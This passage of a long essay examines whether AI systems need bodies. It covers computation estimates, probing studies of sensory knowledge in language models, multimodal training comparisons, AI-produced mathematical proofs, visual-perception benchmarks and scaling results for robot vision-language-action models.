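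Her evidence is that the brain systems for thinking have rich connections to those for sensing and moving, and that many abstract concepts seem to build on bodily ones. This evidence is about only human thinking. Mitchell concludes only that it is not at all clear that intelligence can be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self. Her criticism is stronger if we apply it to learning, because an estimate of how much computation an adult brain performs doesn't show how the brain acquired its knowledge. According to the report itself, the right software might be very hard to create.

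One reply is that even if the body does some of our thinking, it can only multiply the computation required by some factor. That factor might be close to 1, because nearly all the body's information processing takes place in the brain. If a brain has 86 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each connection stores four bytes, the total is 344 terabytes, while a page of handwritten notes holds a few kilobytes. To be generous to embodied cognition, suppose the factor is 100. If the computation available for training grows *g* times a year, making up for a factor *F* takes

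ln *F* / ln *g* years

If computation grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes ln 100 / ln 4, or about 3.3 years. The computation used in the largest training runs grew at roughly that rate until the mid-2020s, but the current rate is uncertain because companies disclose little. Better methods also make each operation more useful. Patel and Han measured the gains from data and model recipes in small models. If those gains multiply, they amount to a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year.

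| Yearly growth in effective computation | Delay if the body is worth a factor of 10 | Factor of 100 | Factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (better data and recipes only) | 3.6 years | 7.2 years | 10.8 years |
| 4 times (more computation only) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 7.6 times (both) | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |

A delay of this size would upset a forecast for the next two years but not the broader case for scaling. The calculation assumes that growth continues. If computation became too expensive before it had grown a hundredfold, the factor would be a barrier rather than a delay. The calculation also assumes that the factor is the same for every task. The walking machines suggest that it varies, since good legs greatly reduce the control needed for walking but don't help with a proof about prime numbers.

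Treating the body as a factor has a more basic problem. The calculation assumes that a body contributes more of what a computer already has, but a body may instead contribute interaction with the world. In *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, Mitchell's point is that it is a mistake to believe machine learning can extract common sense from data "without substantial interaction with the world".

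The two causal models with the variables *X* and *Y* illustrate this. If a system has only observed the variables, more computation cannot help it tell the models apart, but setting *X* a few times can. What the system lacks cannot be expressed as a multiple of computation, so growth in computation, however fast, will not eventually make up for it.

The system could still get that interaction without a body, and a simulator can generate it by computation. Gupta and colleagues' processors completed 20 billion interactions in less than 16 hours. A single physical robot acting 200 times a second, the rate at which the MIT robot's control program ran, would need more than three years of continuous activity to complete as many. Simulation works for walking because engineers already know the laws that govern rigid limbs on hard ground. Nobody knows the rules for a new drug in a human cell well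 enough to simulate them, so someone has to give the cell the drug and wait for the result.

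## What language models learn about the physical world from text

A text-only model has no senses and has never moved. If understanding the physical world requires one's own bodily experience, the model should do badly on questions about how things look, taste and move.

Researchers test this in two ways. They can put the same questions to models and people, such as how strongly one experiences a lemon by tasting it, and compare the answers. They can also look for the information inside the model, which turns each word it reads into a long list of numbers, its internal state *h*. To find out whether that state contains a city's location, a researcher takes some cities and fits a formula such as

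latitude = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. Researchers call this a linear probe. It is too simple to contain much geography of its own, so if it also gives the right latitude for new cities, the information was probably in the model's state.

### Colours, directions and places

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-only models' representations of colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The two matched significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. A year later Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few examples of what a word like "left" means in a small grid drawn with text characters, then tested them on related words like "right". Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often extend the examples to directions and colours that were not in them. In 2023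 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal states of the Llama 2 models.

Raja Marjieh and colleagues used the other method and prompted GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli of six kinds, including colours, musical pitches and tastes. The ratings correlated with human judgments for all six, and the colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel.

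Text can contain a map because people mention neighbouring towns together more often than distant ones, so patterns of words carry information about distance. Distances determine the shape of a map but not its orientation, since rotating the map or flipping it over leaves them unchanged. The positions of three towns that are not in a line are then enough to work out all the others. A model could likewise learn from text how directions or colours relate to one another, and then need only a few examples to connect them with the world. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a learner must connect at least 1% of words, or about 400, with the world before those words can accurately define the rest.

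Chalmers reads the work on colours and directions as showing that text-only and multimodal models arrange these concepts in nearly the same way. He adds that a little further training can adapt a text-only model's representations to controlling a body.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, however. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, therefore removed information and watched which abilities suffered. They averaged a multimodal model's internal states for text and for images, and took the difference as a direction *v* of length 1. They then deleted that direction while the model worked on problems in words:

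new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Deleting certain directions from the internal representations of the multimodal model Chameleon-7B lowered its accuracy at following a described route by 27.6 percentage points and raised its accuracy on true-or-false logic by 5.6. Deleting random directions had no comparable effect. In another model, BAGEL, a probe reached 73% accuracy using one such direction, but deleting that direction did no particular damage to spatial reasoning.

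Qwen2.5-7B is a text-only model that developers later extended to handle images. When Zhang and colleagues took the direction from the extended version and deleted it from the original, the original's performance fell 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on logic tasks. The original had therefore learned from text at least part of the structure that the extended version uses for spatial reasoning. The same test on LLaMA-7B, a text-only counterpart of Chameleon, found almost no effect. This is weak evidence that LLaMA-7B lacked such structure, because models trained separately may store the same information along different directions.

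### Ratings of thousands of words

Each of these studies covered a few subjects in which text might be unusually informative. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people across 18 features of thousands of English words. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. Seven features, such as how good, exciting or concrete a thing is, do not refer directly to the body. Six concern the senses (touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight and sensations inside the body), and five concern actions with different parts of the body.

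Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. When the researchers asked a model how strongly it experienced a word through its senses or movements, it responded that it had no body. They then asked how strongly humans experience the word, so the test measured knowledge about people.

The models' ratings of words were fairly similar to people's on features unrelated to the body. Similarity here is Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For how good or bad a thing is, the correlation with the average human rating was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. For concreteness, it was 0.71 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. The two models were nearly level on excitement, at 0.64 each, and on the sense of control a word gives, at 0.62 and 0.63.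 On features that do involve the body, GPT-4's correlation was 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm.

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table counts the features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Features | Words | GPT-3.5 (text only) | PaLM (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
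|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 5,553 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4,442 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Motor | 4,442 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A further analysis compared how people and models group words. For example, pasta and roses both have strong smells, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are also considered. For OpenAI's models, the match with people's groupings was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor features. For Google's models, it was about 0.23 lower for both. The models were therefore more consistently weak on movement than on the senses.

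The result supports a mild domain claim, though part of the gap may come from the method. Conde and colleagues used the same two surveys with other models and also found weaker agreement about the senses than about most other features. But in one of their examples, people rated the word "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste, GPT-4o rated it 4.49, and the small text-only model Gemma-2-9B rated it 0.01. The text of a model trained on much of the internet almost certainly included the fact that lemons are sour, so it seems more likely that Gemma-2-9B failed to use the scale properly than that it never learned the fact.

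Researchers can avoid this problem by predicting the ratings from a model's representations instead of asking the model for them. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) applies this method to simple word representations built from text alone, partly to prevent images or ratings in a model's training data from distorting the comparison. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) compares such predictions for invented words with people's choices. The correlation was 0.69 for hearing, 0.56 for sight and 0.54 for taste, but only 0.18 for smell and −0.14 for actions with the mouth. The unevenness therefore doesn't come only from errors in how models use rating scales.

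Sensory and motor features also make up only part of what people think about. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott cites an estimate that a five-word utterance has a 73% chance of containing a word at least as abstract as "idea". He also describes a 2018 model that could draw on text and images to predict which words people find similar. It did best with images for concrete words and with text for abstract ones.

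### Whether pictures made the difference

Xu and colleagues looked for signs that images explained why GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. They first measured how strongly each feature correlated with sight in the human ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for how easily people can picture a thing, for example, and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 tended to improve more on features that correlated more strongly with sight. The strength of this correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini.

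This fits the idea that images help, but the models in each pair differed in more than images, and their makers published few details. The study's other results suggest that those differences mattered a lot. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another. GPT-4's was only 0.05 below, although photographs don't record taste. Gemini had also trained on images, but it fell short of human agreement on every sensory feature. DeepSeek-V3 trained on text alone, and Xu and colleagues report that it performed about as well as GPT-4.

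Conde and colleagues also found that multimodal models were no better than the other models they tested at rating how strongly people experience things by sight. Marjieh's team found that training on images did not reliably give GPT-4 a particular advantage on visual judgments. There is therefore better evidence that text conveys movement and some senses poorly than that adding images corrects this.

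### Senses and tasks that do not involve them

The case for scaling depends more on whether senses improve thinking in general. The multimodal version of GPT-4 did slightly better than the text-only version on some exams. Chalmers suggests that its training images may have contained relevant facts missing from its text. Outsiders could not check how else the two versions differed. Since then, researchers have trained smaller models in matched pairs.

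In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 250 billion tokens of text, with or without a further 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. The largest models scored about the same on 16 text-only tests, averaging 44.8% without images and 46.0% with them. The clearest gain was in spatial reasoning, such as finding a way through a maze described in words, where the score rose from 36.0% to 41.4%. That test accounts for about a quarter of the difference between the averages.

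The spatial gain is promising but uncertain. The text-only model had scored 40.3% on the same test shortly before the end of training, so chance variation between measurements is nearly as large as the gain. The multimodal model also used 30% more computation.

Wu's team calculated what images cost in computation too. With three multimodal tokens for every ten of text, a model needed only 90% as much computation on text to predict text equally well. But it also had to process the multimodal tokens, so its total was

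1.3 × 0.90 = 1.17

times that of a text-only model. Images therefore taught the model something useful about text, but more text would have been a cheaper way to learn it. This counts against the efficiency claim as far as passive images and the prediction of text are concerned, though it doesn't test what a learner would gain by moving and acting.

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that adding video without captions to the training data left the prediction of ordinary web text as good as before or slightly better, while adding images with captions made it slightly worse. They suspect that the captions caused the decline, because the language of captions differs from that of normal text.

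Training on images can also improve a skill that seems unrelated to sight. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, gave models long lists of statements such as "Mary lives in Paris" and asked where one of the people lived. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B was right 62.6% of the time, while the version with further training on images was right 76.0% of the time.

To find out why, they trained a small model to match coloured shapes with labels. After training on text descriptions of up to eight shapes, it made no errors on lists of that length but was right only 37.2% of the time on longer ones. It had learned to find answers by their position in the list. Images have no such order, so further training on them led the model to match by content instead. Its accuracy on the longer text lists then rose to 69.5%.

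Pictures gave the model a better way of searching, but a model can also gain this without them. When the researchers inserted meaningless tokens between the items in a text-only model's lists, its accuracy rose to 57.5%, an improvement nearly two-thirds as large as the one from pictures.

More visual training doesn't always help. *LMM-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with images made a small model better at those problems but worse at reasoning in text, as its answers became shorter and less detailed.

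Transfer in the other direction, from text to vision, looks at least as strong. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), models given a fixed amount of visual data understood images better with every addition of text, up to 200 billion additional tokens. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained models on different kinds of text before adding vision. Code, mathematics and academic writing gave the models a lasting advantage in visual reasoning. A little text about how things look was crucial, but more of it soon stopped helping. Perception depended more on the visual component and on later training with images. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar division between reasoning and perception in a model that handles sound and video. Training the model to reason in text raised all nine of its audio-visual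 reasoning scores but worsened its perception.

So far, reasoning seems to carry over between text and images much better than perception does. This evidence fits the claim that learning without sight limits a model's perception and perhaps its spatial reasoning. It gives little support to the idea that a model must see before it can reason well about other things, although nobody has run such matched comparisons on models as large as today's best.

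### Whether models borrow human bodies

There are two common explanations of how a model learns so much about a world it has never sensed. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Han and colleagues support, text and images both reflect the same world, and a powerful enough model can recover the world's structure from either. The other explanation is that text-only models rely on what people learned through their bodies, by looking, tasting and walking around, and then wrote down. Chalmers calls something similar an indirect sort of sensory grounding.

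Both explanations can be true, since the structure is in the text largely because people with bodies put it there. But the idea of borrowing might seem to imply that a model can never know more about the physical world than people do. The example of the map shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that 1,000 towns lie on a flat plain and that travellers have recorded some of the distances between them exactly. The first three towns need three distances, and each later town needs its distances from three towns already on the map:

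distances between all pairs of towns: 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

distances that fix the whole map: 3 + 997 × 3 = 2,994

Given the right 0.6% of the distances, a reader who never leaves home can work out the other 99.4%, including many that nobody has measured. Real reports are less exact and often contradict one another, but a model can likewise infer facts that appear in none of its sources by combining information from several of them.

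A language model cannot locate a town that no traveller has visited. The data-processing inequality sets this limit on any closed system, and learning from other people's recorded observations doesn't remove it. To learn something that existing records don't settle, the model needs new observations.

Those observations can come from instruments instead of a body. Nobody can see X-rays or feel a weak magnetic field, so physicists learn about them from instruments, and a system without a body can read the same measurements.

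Models learn least from text about things people know how to do but have never written down. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' weakness on movement: people may describe movement less often, or concepts of movement may depend more on bodily experience. If the first is right, recordings of movement could supply what text leaves out. GPT-4's results slightly favour the first explanation, because its ratings for actions with the hand and arm matched individual people's ratings at least as closely as those people's ratings matched one another. But these ratings test whether a model knows that people hold a glass with their hands, which is much easier than knowing how hard to grip a wet one.

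## What AI systems without bodies have achieved and where they fail

In the second half of 2026, AI systems without bodies solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Some of the same systems still make mistakes when they count coffee mugs in a picture. These results are a better guide to how far a system can get without a body than ratings of single words, which only test what a model knows about bodies.

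### Proofs about arithmetic, waves and needles

In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that some calculations have no shortcut. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, gives the example of a grid with 1, 2, 3 in its first row, 4, 5, 6 in its second and 7, 8, 9 in its third. Two standard ways of combining the numbers differ only in their signs:

determinant: 1(45 − 48) − 2(36 − 42) + 3(32 − 35) = 0

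permanent: 1(45 + 48) + 2(36 + 42) + 3(32 + 35) = 450

Each sum, written out in full, has *n*! terms for a grid with *n* rows, or about 2.4 × 10^18 terms for 20 rows. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only a few thousand operations for a grid of that size. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, implies that none exists that uses only addition and multiplication.

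Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another about four hours later, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the details. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

exp(*c*(ln *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c*(ln *n*)^(1/3))

for some positive constant *c*. A shortcut like the determinant's needs only a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Here the exponent itself rises without limit as *n* grows, so it eventually overtakes any fixed power. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still enough.

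Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof and wrote the 70-page paper. The model also produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* had announced a proof of the 1991 local smoothing conjecture. A circular ripple travelling inwards briefly piles up at its centre before spreading out again. Roughly, the conjecture says that such peaks are too brief to matter much when averaged over a short period. The conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn through every direction. Human mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only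 in 2025, whereas the new proof covers every dimension. OpenAI's models found it on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day.

These problems are about movement and space. If spatial concepts come from moving an upright body around, as Lakoff and Johnson argued, one might expect a system without a body to do badly at such problems. Models that solve them either don't need that experience when formulas describe the space, or got enough of it secondhand from text.

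The models also do more than repeat what experts have written. The work needed to multiply two *n* × *n* grids of numbers grows as *n*^ω. The method taught in schools gives ω = 3, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered this to about 2.81. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true value was 2. In autumn 2026 OpenAI proved that the value is exactly 9/4.

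Still, the models draw heavily on human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding a favourite construction of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Other methods the models use seem foreign to people. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a conjecture that OpenAI's model proved. She described the new code at the centre of the proof as "alien craziness". Shapiro's remark about the spherical being seems to apply here, since a thinker with a different history may have different concepts that work just as well.

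### How many problems, and how many failures

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, AI systems or people working with them resolved 32 in six months. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. One might suspect that computers mostly search for counterexamples, but these made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade.

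The successes come with many failures. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it published results for roughly 9% of them. By its own count, 63% of the 372, or about 234, were complete solutions. Each result took about three hours of the kind of computing that ChatGPT Pro subscribers use. Almost all came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so people did not steer the model through those proofs.

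AI systems can also carry out long software projects. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude had translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising. An AI system has plenty to check its work against in such a translation, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

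### An exam in easy questions

In November 2026, Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that test the same skill. To expose weaknesses, the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong at least once. They also required that at least three out of four people answer the original correctly. Each model answered every question six times, without any tools.

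The exam measures consistency as well as accuracy. If a model is right in *c* of its six answers to a question, the chance that four answers picked at random are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*m*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *m*. One wrong answer in six lowers this from 1 to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, which is the chance of 16 right answers out of 16.

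The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but their consistency scores averaged 85.8%. People averaged 90.8% on the original questions, below the best models' accuracy on a single try, but nobody tested people for consistency. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers right in a row only about 21% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models seldom lack the underlying ability, because they get at least one answer right in nearly every family of questions. That standard is generous, since a model could count the mugs in one picture but be unable to make out those in another. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries and answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries. Extra tries barely helped, so most of its remaining mistakes were on questions it got wrong nearly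 every time.

About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common was misjudging a position, direction or path, followed by miscounting objects. An AI judge classified the errors, and a second AI judge agreed with it in 84% of cases. Since 58% of the questions include an image, these figures imply that questions with images were answered wrongly at least twice as often as questions without them. The number of questions with images therefore only partly explains the large share of visual errors.

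More reasoning helped much less with vision than with other tasks. The table gives the consistency scores of Gemini 4 Carbon at two settings.

| Type of question | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Across the whole exam, the model used an average of 29 tokens of reasoning at the low setting and 6,616 at the high one. With about 228 times as much reasoning, it gained 42 points in mathematics and only 3 in vision. This matters for scaling because longer reasoning is one of the main ways companies now use computation.

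People and the models found different kinds of questions difficult. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and rules (76%). The models' accuracy on the final set ranged from 98% on mathematics and rules to 83% on vision.

### Seeing and looking again

The domain claim predicts this pattern, but the lack of a body may not be the cause. Models could also do poorly on visual tasks because their training images lack detail or because the software that converts pictures into tokens loses information.

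*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested an explanation closer to embodied cognition, that models do not keep looking back at an image as they reason. Its 17 kinds of task, such as tracing a tangled rope past a series of labels, require an observer to keep returning to the picture. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the tasks, while three people averaged 96.1%. More reasoning hardly narrowed the gap.

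AI agents that could write and run their own programs to analyse the pictures did much better, solving between 24.7% and 50.6% of the items. Acting and then looking again therefore seems to help, as embodied theorists would expect, but an agent can do this through software instead of a body. The agents were still far behind people, partly because they often failed to detect when their programs had gone wrong. The test had only 85 items, and companies have since replaced the models tested.

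Newer models are better at visual tasks. On the visual part of Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 had a consistency score of 30.5%, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. These gains came without any of the models gaining a body. If the visual weakness came from lacking a body, it should have been harder to reduce with better training alone.

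The weakness remains, though. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models on 2,876 items, and all eight failed on 16% of the items in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added to the test later, ranked first on more abilities than any other model but still trailed on some, including colour perception.

Failures on visual questions can also reflect poor sight rather than poor thinking. A blind mathematician would fail most of the visual questions in these exams, but nobody would conclude that the mathematician lacked general intelligence. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures on questions that call for an intuitive reading of a scene. It attributes 53% of them to perception, only 5% to abstract reasoning, and 41% to failures to infer things that the picture did not show directly. Some of this last group may reflect a lack of everyday experience, which better image processing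 would not fix.

### What researchers expected

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey on the future of the field. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question did not mention bodies, so respondents may have had doubts unrelated to embodiment.

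In an earlier, more relevant survey from 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers who work on language whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computation, understand language in some non-trivial sense. About 51% agreed, and 67% agreed when the question was about a multimodal model and mentioned data from images, sensors and actuators.

In the same survey, 17% of respondents thought that existing techniques, scaled up with any resources that might exist this century, would solve practically every important problem in language technology. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would think so.

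The results of 2026 don't prove these researchers wrong, because a system can solve famous problems without having general intelligence, and companies have added much reinforcement learning to the techniques of 2022. But expert opinion is a poor guide when the field changes this quickly. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls someone asking at dinner whether an AI proof of that hypothesis was still several years away. The next morning, Aaronson woke to the news that Levent Alpöge had obtained one from Anthropic's models, with 17.4 million lines of Lean.

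### Whether digital feedback replaces a body

The mathematical results are strong evidence against any version of the impossibility claim that rules out original abstract work by a system without a body. A defender could reply that general intelligence involves more than mathematics, and that these systems were never cut off from the world. The second point is true, so the results do not test Heylighen's prediction about a sealed system.

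Software may instead give these systems much of what embodied theorists think a body provides. When an agent writing a proof in Lean proposes a step, for example, the checker either accepts it or reports what is still missing, and the agent can revise the step and try again. Like an outfielder, it can correct its course as it goes instead of planning everything in advance. Rerunning the checker is its equivalent of looking at the world again, as Brooks's robots do, and changing one line to see what happens is an intervention in Pearl's sense.

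An agent using a proof checker is only partly like a fielder catching a ball, because the ball keeps falling while the fielder thinks, whereas the proof checker waits. Theorists who hold that thinking is bodily movement will not accept typing as a substitute, and Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would object that the agent has nothing of its own at stake. Neither objection gives an example of mathematics that the agent could not do.

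A more practical limit resembles the symbol grounding problem, because Lean cannot connect its symbols with what they are supposed to be about. It can confirm that a proof follows from a set of definitions, but not that the definitions capture what mathematicians meant. When OpenAI released its October results, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Someone has to check this, but a mathematician can do it by reading, without any other bodily skill.

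Digital feedback also makes mistakes cheap. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. After 30 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

and the checker can pick out the proof that works. Failed attempts cost only computation, which scaling supplies. Many physical jobs offer no such second chance. If a machine performs each step correctly 98% of the time and cannot undo its mistakes, its chance of getting through 100 steps without one is

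0.98^100 ≈ 13%

Surgery therefore requires success every time, unlike mathematics, where one success is enough. This difference may explain part of the gap between the models' best and worst results, because the mathematical systems could fail thousands of times without penalty, while Humanity's First Exam counted every mistake.

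## Whether physical skill in robots improves with scale

In autumn 2026, while AI models were proving mathematical conjectures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, controlling two simulated robot arms, failed in all 50 attempts to put tubes into a rack. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in 1988. He observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but engineers could hardly give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

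Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how hard they are. He thought abstract reasoning, which is perhaps 100,000 years old, feels difficult because people are not yet very good at it. If he was right, physical skill takes a long search to find, but a machine could still acquire it. Robotics companies that scale up data and computation are betting that they can repeat enough of that search.

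### How a vision-language-action model works

Many robot developers now use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. For RT-2, an early example from 2023, Google DeepMind trained a vision-language model on web data and recorded robot movements so that knowledge from the web could guide the robot (Xu, Xu and colleagues, *The Curse of Precision*, 2026).

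Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, describe a recent design:

1. A vision-language model turns the images and the instruction into lists of numbers.
2. A second network, the action head, receives these numbers and the current position of the robot's arms.
3. The action head starts from random numbers and turns them, in four steps, into a short series of motor commands.
4. The robot carries out some of the commands, its cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

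The action head learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing the task correctly. Training mixes a recorded series of commands *A* with random noise ε:

mixture = (1 − τ)ε + τ*A*

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and must predict *A* − ε, the change from the noise to the recorded movement. If the recorded command is 10, the noise is 2 and τ is ½, the mixture is 6 and the correct prediction is 8. When the robot is in use, there is no recording, so the network relies on the images and the instruction to turn noise into a suitable movement.

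Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) has a similar structure. It combines a language model with four billion parameters and an action network with 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company reports that the model got a new robot to fold laundry without any laundry data for that robot.

### Why movement data are scarce

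People have written trillions of words online for their own purposes, but hardly anyone records exactly how their hands move. The largest collection of such recordings may belong to the robotics company Generalist, which had more than half a million hours of them by April 2026. The training text in LeCun's comparison would take a person about 500 million hours to read, a thousand times as long.

The most direct source of robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot while it records. This is expensive, and operators tend to move slowly because they cannot feel what the robot touches. Generalist instead pays for recordings of people at work. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, the workers wear pincers that capture small movements and visual information. Ordinary video of people is even more plentiful, but it doesn't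 record forces or the exact commands a robot would need.

Simulation is inexpensive and lets researchers vary things that are hard to vary in reality, such as a robot's body. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single control program on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then worked on real robots without further training. But simulators are less reliable when objects bend, slip or stick.

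A world model, which predicts how a situation will change, can serve as a simulator that nobody has to program by hand. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned such a model mainly from Minecraft video game data and practised inside it. *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026), an article in the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报, reports that Dreamer 4 worked out how to collect diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions. However, Minecraft has simpler physics than a real kitchen.

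### What gets better with scale

In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues varied the number of places and objects in a robot's training data. As that number grew, success with unfamiliar places and objects rose roughly as a power law. Adding variety helped far more than adding demonstrations in the same setting. With data that four people collected in one afternoon, robots succeeded about 90% of the time at two tasks in places that weren't in the training data.

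Generalist varied the amount of data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, fits the formula

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α

where *D* is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, *L* is the error in predicting the next action after further training on a particular job, and *D*c and α are constants that depend on the job. Size mattered too. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped learning from additional data, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. The company sees an echo of Moravec's paradox here, because researchers had observed the same stalling in language models only at about a hundredth of that size.

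A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot finishes the job, so success rates are better evidence. Generalist published these for its next model, GEN-1:

| Task | Without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Each GEN-1 result needed only about an hour of data from the robot itself. But the company chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that other tasks did not reach 99%. GEN-1 also had better training methods than GEN-0, including reinforcement learning, so the last column does not isolate the effect of data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The model succeeded 59% of the time on ten short, simple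 tasks, and 83% after ten steps of training on five minutes of data per task.

World models seem to follow a similar pattern. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fits a variant of the power law to the prediction errors of models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then checks how well the curve predicts the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion.

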